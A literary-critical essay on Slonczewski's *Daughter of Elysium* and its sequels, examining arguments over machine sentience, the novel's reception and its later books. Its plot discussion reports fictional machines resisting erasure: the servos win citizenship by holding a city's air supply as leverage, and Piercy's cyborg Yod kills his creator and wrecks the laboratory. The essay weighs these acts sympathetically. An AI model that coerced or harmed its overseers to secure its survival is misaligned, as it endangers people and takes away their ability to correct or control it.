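1. The Secretary wants the servos to prove that they are sentient before the Fold accepts them.
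2. Machines do some of the Secretary's own thinking, so she can't prove that she is purely human.
3. Nobody should have to pass a test that the examiner would fail.
4. So the Fold can't refuse the servos for lack of proof.

The Secretary came to test for sentience, but Cassi changes the subject to being purely human. A person with a pacemaker isn't purely human either, but that doesn't make the pacemaker a citizen. The Secretary could answer that she doesn't care how much of her is machinery, because she knows she is conscious.

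A weaker version of Cassi's argument survives this. If synthetic neurons do part of the Secretary's thinking, being a machine can't by itself stop something from taking part in a mind, and Plin's confidence loses its main support. Slonczewski makes a similar point about ordinary bodies in *Joan Slonczewski*, an interview with John Knych. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in blood, contains iron, so every human body already combines living and mineral matter, and "sentience could be sentience" in either.

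The Secretary would also find it hard to prove her own consciousness to Cassi. Slonczewski raised this problem with R. U. Sirius, who was interviewing them for Mindplex, by asking how he knew he was self-aware. He said that he was having an experience. Slonczewski called this a very reasonable intuitive belief, but it is available only to the person having the experience. Slonczewski thinks people have to assume either that an AI has no sentience or that it might, and mentions *Daughter of Elysium* as showing what happens when people make certain assumptions.

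The novel makes one of the two possible mistakes about servos look much worse than the other. If the Elysians wrongly assume that servos might be conscious, they give up some obedient service. If they wrongly assume that servos aren't conscious, they have been killing their children's teachers for centuries. The first mistake could still do serious harm, because the Valans manufacture servos. If every servo that claims to be awake becomes a citizen, a Valan factory can produce new voters, and Elysium limits its children by treaty but has no such limit on machines. Sirius asked Slonczewski a related question, whether one should save a human child or an AI program. Slonczewski answered that people bring up such dilemmas to silence reformers, and that real problems call for creative solutions, such as solar panels that shade a soybean crop from the heat. That may often be true, but it doesn't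 settle whom to save when there is time to save only one.

Instead of taking the Secretary's test, Cassi gets her citizenship by impressing the examiner in conversation, which is close to what Turing had in mind.

### A peace under threat

Heresha's argument concerns how two peoples can live together, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what a mind is:

1. A peace is worth having only if both sides can live in it.
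2. Humans can't live in a peace that expels them, and the machines can't live in one that lets humans erase them.
3. So the humans must be able to stay, and the machines must have protection from erasure.

Heresha directs this argument at Cassi, who had proposed the expulsion, but it applies equally to the Elysians and their virus. A promise not to erase anyone would do little for machines that had no standing to enforce it, so the argument also leads to citizenship. It assumes, though, that the servos are a party one can make peace with, and being dangerous does not make them one. By negotiating with Cassi, Heresha has treated her as someone who can keep a promise. The Sharers were ready to do this because they had already accepted Doggie.

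The Elysians changed their minds while the machines controlled a city's air. They may have recognised the servos as persons, or they may only have wanted to survive. Zheron would have understood the second motive, because he let other worlds believe in Urulan's missiles. He thought they might then take his people more seriously, and they did.

The servos might not have won citizenship by asking politely. Summerhawk compares them with Yod, the cyborg in Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* (1991). Two women who programmed Yod ask a town meeting to recognise him as a person. The town prizes freedom, and its people ask him with interest whether and how he feels. But they refer the question of his personhood to a committee and meanwhile send him to blow himself up among their enemies. Yod has no leverage over the town. On Elysium, the most anyone had achieved without a threat was Kal's arrangement,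 which protected a single Nana.

The threat is still awkward in a book by Slonczewski, a pacifist who took many of the plot elements of *A Door into Ocean* from their own experience of protest or from Gene Sharp's writings on nonviolent action. They told Knych that *A Door into Ocean* came partly from disappointment with Ursula Le Guin's *The Word for World Is Forest*, whose forest people, they felt, drove the invaders out only by sinking to the invaders' level. Cassi comes close to doing the same. A strike was the obvious peaceful alternative, but servos run the life support, so people would still have suffocated if every servo had stopped work. The strikers would have had to keep the air flowing and refuse all other work.

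Rights first granted under threat can become genuine later. English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, and the Pope annulled it within weeks because they had used force. Ten years later Henry III reissued it in return for a tax, stating that he did so of his own free will, and that version lasted. Verid's speech does something similar for the servos. She says that her people should have foreseen what happened and that their own training taught the machines to love, neither of which she would need to say if she were merely surrendering.

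The evidence would be stronger if the Elysians were equally fair to a machine that couldn't hurt them. The Sharers had already treated such a machine fairly when they took in a runaway trainsweep, which had no control over anyone's air.

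## How was the novel received, and what became of its machines in later books?

Most reviewers liked *Daughter of Elysium*, and few said much about its machines. Kirkus Reviews (1993) called it "an enormously impressive achievement" for the depth of its cultures, but criticised Slonczewski for reporting events instead of dramatising them. The review mentions the machines' revolt only in one clause, in a list of troubles. It also mistakes the disaster on Bronze Sky for a volcanic eruption, when Blackbear's family was killed by gas from a lake. The Science Fiction of Joan Slonczewski quotes the review's praise but leaves out the complaint that follows.

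In August the reviewer for Publishers Weekly found the family life "touchingly real" and mentioned the machines only as a "potentially lethal adversary" inside Elysium. The reviewer may have been avoiding giving away the ending, although the cover copy reveals it. The short notice in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review recommends the book to science fiction readers "of a classical turn" and doesn't mention the machines. In the specialist press, Sherry Coldsmith reviewed the novel in *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in September 1994, and Lynne Bispham reviewed it in the British journal *Vector* in spring 1995.

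The book won no prizes, and the Science Fiction Awards Database records no nominations for it, though *A Door into Ocean* had won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. Readers of the magazine *Locus* vote each year on the previous year's books, and *Daughter of Elysium* is not among the 25 science fiction novels in the database's *Locus Awards 1994*. The publisher probably wasn't the reason, since Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, also from Morrow and AvoNova, came third.

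Later critics mostly shared the Kirkus reviewer's complaint. In 2019 Deighton, a chemistry graduate, thought "excessive information dumping" marred the book but enjoyed the rare mention of methyl groups in a novel. The SFE entry mentions "some cost to narrative vigour". In 1998 James Schellenberg ranked the novel among the best examples of thoughtful science fiction but found the laboratory scenes too detailed. He also doubted that biologists thousands of years from now would work so much like those of the 1990s. His doubt was reasonable, since real laboratories had begun to catch up with Blackbear's DNA editing within 23 years.

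The critics also mix up the novel's peoples. According to SFE's entry, the Shorans' word for "woman" is "goddess", but the people of Bronze Sky talk that way, as Deighton correctly says. Deighton mistakenly makes the part-gorilla "sims" servants of the Elysians, when they are slaves on Urulan. The novel has so much else to keep track of that it was easy to overlook the machines.

### "The least appreciated part"

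In August 1995, at a convention in St. Paul, Minnesota, Slonczewski told Eric Heideman that the role of the machines was in a way the "least appreciated part" of the book (*An Interview With Joan Slonczewski*, 1997).

Slonczewski is partly responsible for reviewers treating the machines' revolution as a late twist. They told Heideman that the novel has four basic cultures, and the machines' is not one of them. They called the machines the issue "nobody has thought about", with a revolution going on underneath everyone without their realising it. Even Schellenberg, who counts the nano-sentients as a fifth culture, quotes the conversation about the house's vacation as one of the book's "bits of humour". The conversation is funny, but it is also an early sign that a servo has wishes of its own.

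Slonczewski also blamed fashion, saying that writers had once liked stories about robots gaining consciousness but now preferred cyborgs, people with machine extensions, and that nobody seemed interested in what would happen when everyday machines became conscious. Robot stories hadn't entirely gone out of fashion, though. Amy Thomson's *Virtual Girl*, whose heroine is a robot who becomes self-aware, came fifth among first novels in the same *Locus* poll. But her inventor builds her to be a companion, so readers expect a person from the start, as they wouldn't with a machine that carries a robe.

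When Penelope Ebbits, an audience member, asked what it would take to build a machine that could wake up, Slonczewski answered that it would need connections as complex as those of a human brain. Slonczewski had also noticed that computers could pilot spaceships before they could clean a house, and thought housework suited machines that learn by trial and error. This might explain why the Windclans' house grows so peculiar, but it doesn't explain why Doggie woke.

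As for the crowding, Slonczewski admitted that they had perhaps tried to do too many things at once. Their defence was that nobody in real life gets to deal with one ethical issue at a time. They thought Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* a great book about terraforming, the remaking of a planet to suit humans, but said that many other issues were simply absent from it. (Robinson's sequel, *Green Mars*, won the *Locus* poll that left out *Daughter of Elysium*.)

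### Summerhawk's cyborgs

Summerhawk gives the machines far more attention than any of these reviewers. She grew up reading science fiction in the 1950s, when she had to imagine its male heroes as women, and she asks whether stories about intelligent machines can loosen fixed ideas of what men and women are. She draws on Donna Haraway's essay *A Cyborg Manifesto*, which defines a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism. Haraway hoped that people who were comfortable with such hybrids would stop treating other boundaries as natural, including the one between masculine and feminine. She also warned that the same technology could impose a "grid of control" on the planet.

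Summerhawk finds both the hope and the danger in Marge Piercy's *He, She and It*. An inventor named Avram builds Yod to defend a free town, Tikva, against a corporation. Malkah and her granddaughter Shira program Yod, who turns out to want intimacy more than sex, a preference people usually attribute to women. For once, Summerhawk writes, women get to design their ideal of a man. But Avram can destroy Yod by touching a button, and has already destroyed his predecessors. When the town orders Yod on a suicide mission, he arranges a second explosion that kills Avram and wrecks the laboratory. He leaves a message that a weapon should not be conscious.

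Summerhawk argues that the machines in both novels have the same position relative to humans that women have had relative to men. She compares Avram's button and the Elysians' virus to the violence men use to keep women subordinate. The word "cleanse" also reminds her of the ethnic cleansing then going on in Bosnia.

Summerhawk's reading works best for the Nanas, who look female and do work that many societies have assigned to women and taken for granted. It works less well for the rest of Elysium, because Slonczewski described the Elysians to Heideman as a genderless culture, and the servos spare both men and women from looking after children. That makes the servos look more like a slave class than like wives. Slonczewski has pointed in this direction too, telling Mindplex that their thinking about sentience came partly from the journal of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned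 against slavery. Summerhawk also exaggerates when she says that the story unfolds through the eyes of a mother and daughter, because much of it follows Blackbear.

Unlike Yod, who tells Shira that he isn't a robot but "a fusion of machine and lab-created biological components", the servos aren't cyborgs. They are nanoplast and molecular machinery from a Valan factory. Summerhawk calls them "biobased", and Slonczewski does think of living cells as full of machines, but by that standard every living thing would be a cyborg and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Slonczewski also contrasts cyborgs with everyday machines that wake up, and the servos belong to the second group.

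The Secretary of the Free Fold, who has synthetic neurons, is an obvious cyborg. Summerhawk rightly notes that Cassi's questioning of the Secretary recalls Piercy. In Piercy's novel, Shira lists everyone's implants and artificial organs for Yod and tells him, "We're all cyborgs". Shira says this to console a powerless machine, while Cassi uses the same idea to unsettle the official who will decide her case. Cassi's questions have force because she is a machine and the Secretary is supposed not to be one.

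Summerhawk thinks Cassi becomes a citizen, while Yod dies, because the society around Cassi makes a happier ending possible. She notes that a woman heads the Fold, some of its peoples are matriarchal, the Sharers are ready to accept servos, and Cassi has learned compassion from Kal, who is gay.

Piercy's novel is evidence against this explanation. Tikva's founding principles include a good deal of anarchist feminism, yet the town sends Yod to his death. Elysium had the Sharers as neighbours throughout the centuries when it was wiping its Nanas' memories. The machines' different situations seem to matter more. Yod is the only one of his kind, Avram is confident of building another, and the question of Yod's rights comes up just when the town most needs a weapon. Elysium's emergency is the machines themselves, so it can't resolve the emergency by sacrificing them.

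Scholars have since paid more attention to Slonczewski's other books. Clarke's collection *Posthuman Biopolitics*, the first book of essays on Slonczewski's fiction, grew out of two conference panels in Houston in 2015. Its preface calls the critical reception until then "broad but modest" and lists the extension of human rights to nonhumans among the novels' themes. But of the seven essays, two are about *A Door into Ocean*, two are about *The Highest Frontier* (2011), and two begin with *The Children Star* (1998). Only Clarke's own essay, on narration, covers the whole Elysium Cycle.

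### Life as a citizen

*Daughter of Elysium* ends without showing how the machines live once they are citizens. Slonczewski told Heideman that the next book would follow the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's answer, in which society buys the machines off and they end up earning money and finding partners like everyone else. A Sentients Association would also campaign for rights and affirmative action, which suggests that citizenship had not ended discrimination.

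That next book was *The Children Star*. Slonczewski wanted to write something tighter that a magazine might serialise, and the novel, about a third shorter than its predecessor, ran in *Analog*. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Children Star* (1998), it takes place two hundred years later, when conscious machines, now called "sentients", work beside humans as miners and scientists on the planet Prokaryon.

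One sentient who has won her freedom, the Reverend Mother Artemis, belongs to a religious order that rescues orphans from a plague on L'li. She has nanoplast hands and a screen for a face, and Slonczewski modelled her on the many-breasted goddess Artemis of Ephesus. She does much the same work as a Nana, but now as a vocation. This may be the closest these books come to the "higher service" that Cassi mentioned to Doggie.

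Slonczewski's Kenyon College study guide to *The Children Star* has students compare Mother Artemis, a machine who is good with children, with Sarai, a Sharer scientist who has to remind herself that children get hungry. The guide describes sentients as "descended" from machines and lists them beside the half-gorilla citizens, who are descended from slaves. Khral, one of these citizens, is also a scientist. So two groups that people in the earlier novel denied full standing now help investigate whether Prokaryon has intelligent natives.

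In a later book, Verid, by now more than a thousand years old, takes a great personal risk on behalf of intelligent microbes. In the study guide, Slonczewski asks students whether they would risk their lives for an intelligent strain of the AIDS virus. Slonczewski also wrote there, in about 2000, that the idea of machines and apes as "human" citizens was "just around the corner", but still had to argue for AI personhood in 2026.

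*Brain Plague* (2000) gives a less comfortable picture of machine citizens. An artist on Valedon, where the servos once came from, agrees to carry a colony of intelligent microbes in her head. Publishers Weekly's review, "Brain Plague" (2000), discusses the microbes at length but never mentions conscious machines, though the planet has plenty of them. Some are doctors. In the interview that opens Clarke's collection, Slonczewski says that the powerful ones want to control humans by drugging them, while more modest community doctors struggle from one emergency to the next. Elysium's medics already showed a liking for this sort of power when they suspended Blackbear from work for a month. Relations between humans and machines have improved in other ways. The author's note on Allstora's *Minds in Transit* page mentions "humans married to sentient machines", so marriage to a machine, which Kal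 used as a legal trick to protect Cassi, has become ordinary.

Readers of *Brain Plague* asked for a sequel, and *Minds in Transit* appeared in July 2025. Slonczewski told Mindplex that the focus had shifted to the AI characters and to how nonhuman "things" gain human rights. According to the book's publisher, Arc Manor, a world-sized intelligence named Transit hires the artist to design a city. Outlaw machines kidnap human lords for ransom. The artist's house cooks gourmet meals for its residents and for homeless people. Rob Pierson, who reviewed the book in the Quaker magazine Friends Journal, wonders whether the house is a person.

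The argument over machines' rights starts again in *Minds in Transit*, so the nano-sentients' citizenship evidently did not settle it for later machines. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer explains that tiny quantum computers inside the artist's body may be about to become conscious together, and that many people regard them as a threat. The reviewer also complains that Slonczewski gives the characters too many troubles, as Kirkus's readers might have expected after 1993.

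### Humans as mitochondria

Slonczewski's later essays focus more on what humans are turning into than on what they owe their machines. In *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013), a post on their blog Ultraphyte, they suggest that people may be becoming the mitochondria of their machines. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that moved into a larger microbe more than a billion years ago. Human mitochondria keep 37 of some 4,000 bacterial genes, and about 1,500 of the others are now in the cell's nucleus. Copying errors build up faster in mitochondrial DNA, so when a gene was copied into the nucleus, the copy lasted and the original decayed.

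Slonczewski argues that people have been doing something similar since they first put on clothes instead of growing fur. They handed memory over to writing and then to computers, and each time a machine became able to do something, they decided that the ability had never been "really" human. Plin makes this kind of claim in the novel when he says that humans, unlike servos, are musical. Slonczewski replies in the post that computers already write music that listeners can't tell from a person's.

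By Slonczewski's figures, well over half of the bacterial genes were lost entirely rather than moved to the nucleus. If the comparison holds, people might lose some abilities that no machine takes over. But unlike a mitochondrion, which can't get its genes back, someone who has never memorised a telephone number can still learn to. The Elysians are closer to mitochondria than we are, because they can't breathe for long without their servos.

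Slonczewski goes further in *Biped Without Lanthanides*, a talk at the University of California, Davis. She suggests that if people keep narrowing the definition of "human" to exclude machines, they may have very little left for themselves, so it might be less dangerous to grant AI a kind of personhood, with responsibilities as well as rights. The title plays on "featherless biped", a definition of the human being traditionally credited to Plato, which Diogenes is supposed to have answered by plucking a chicken. Lanthanides are metals used in electronics.
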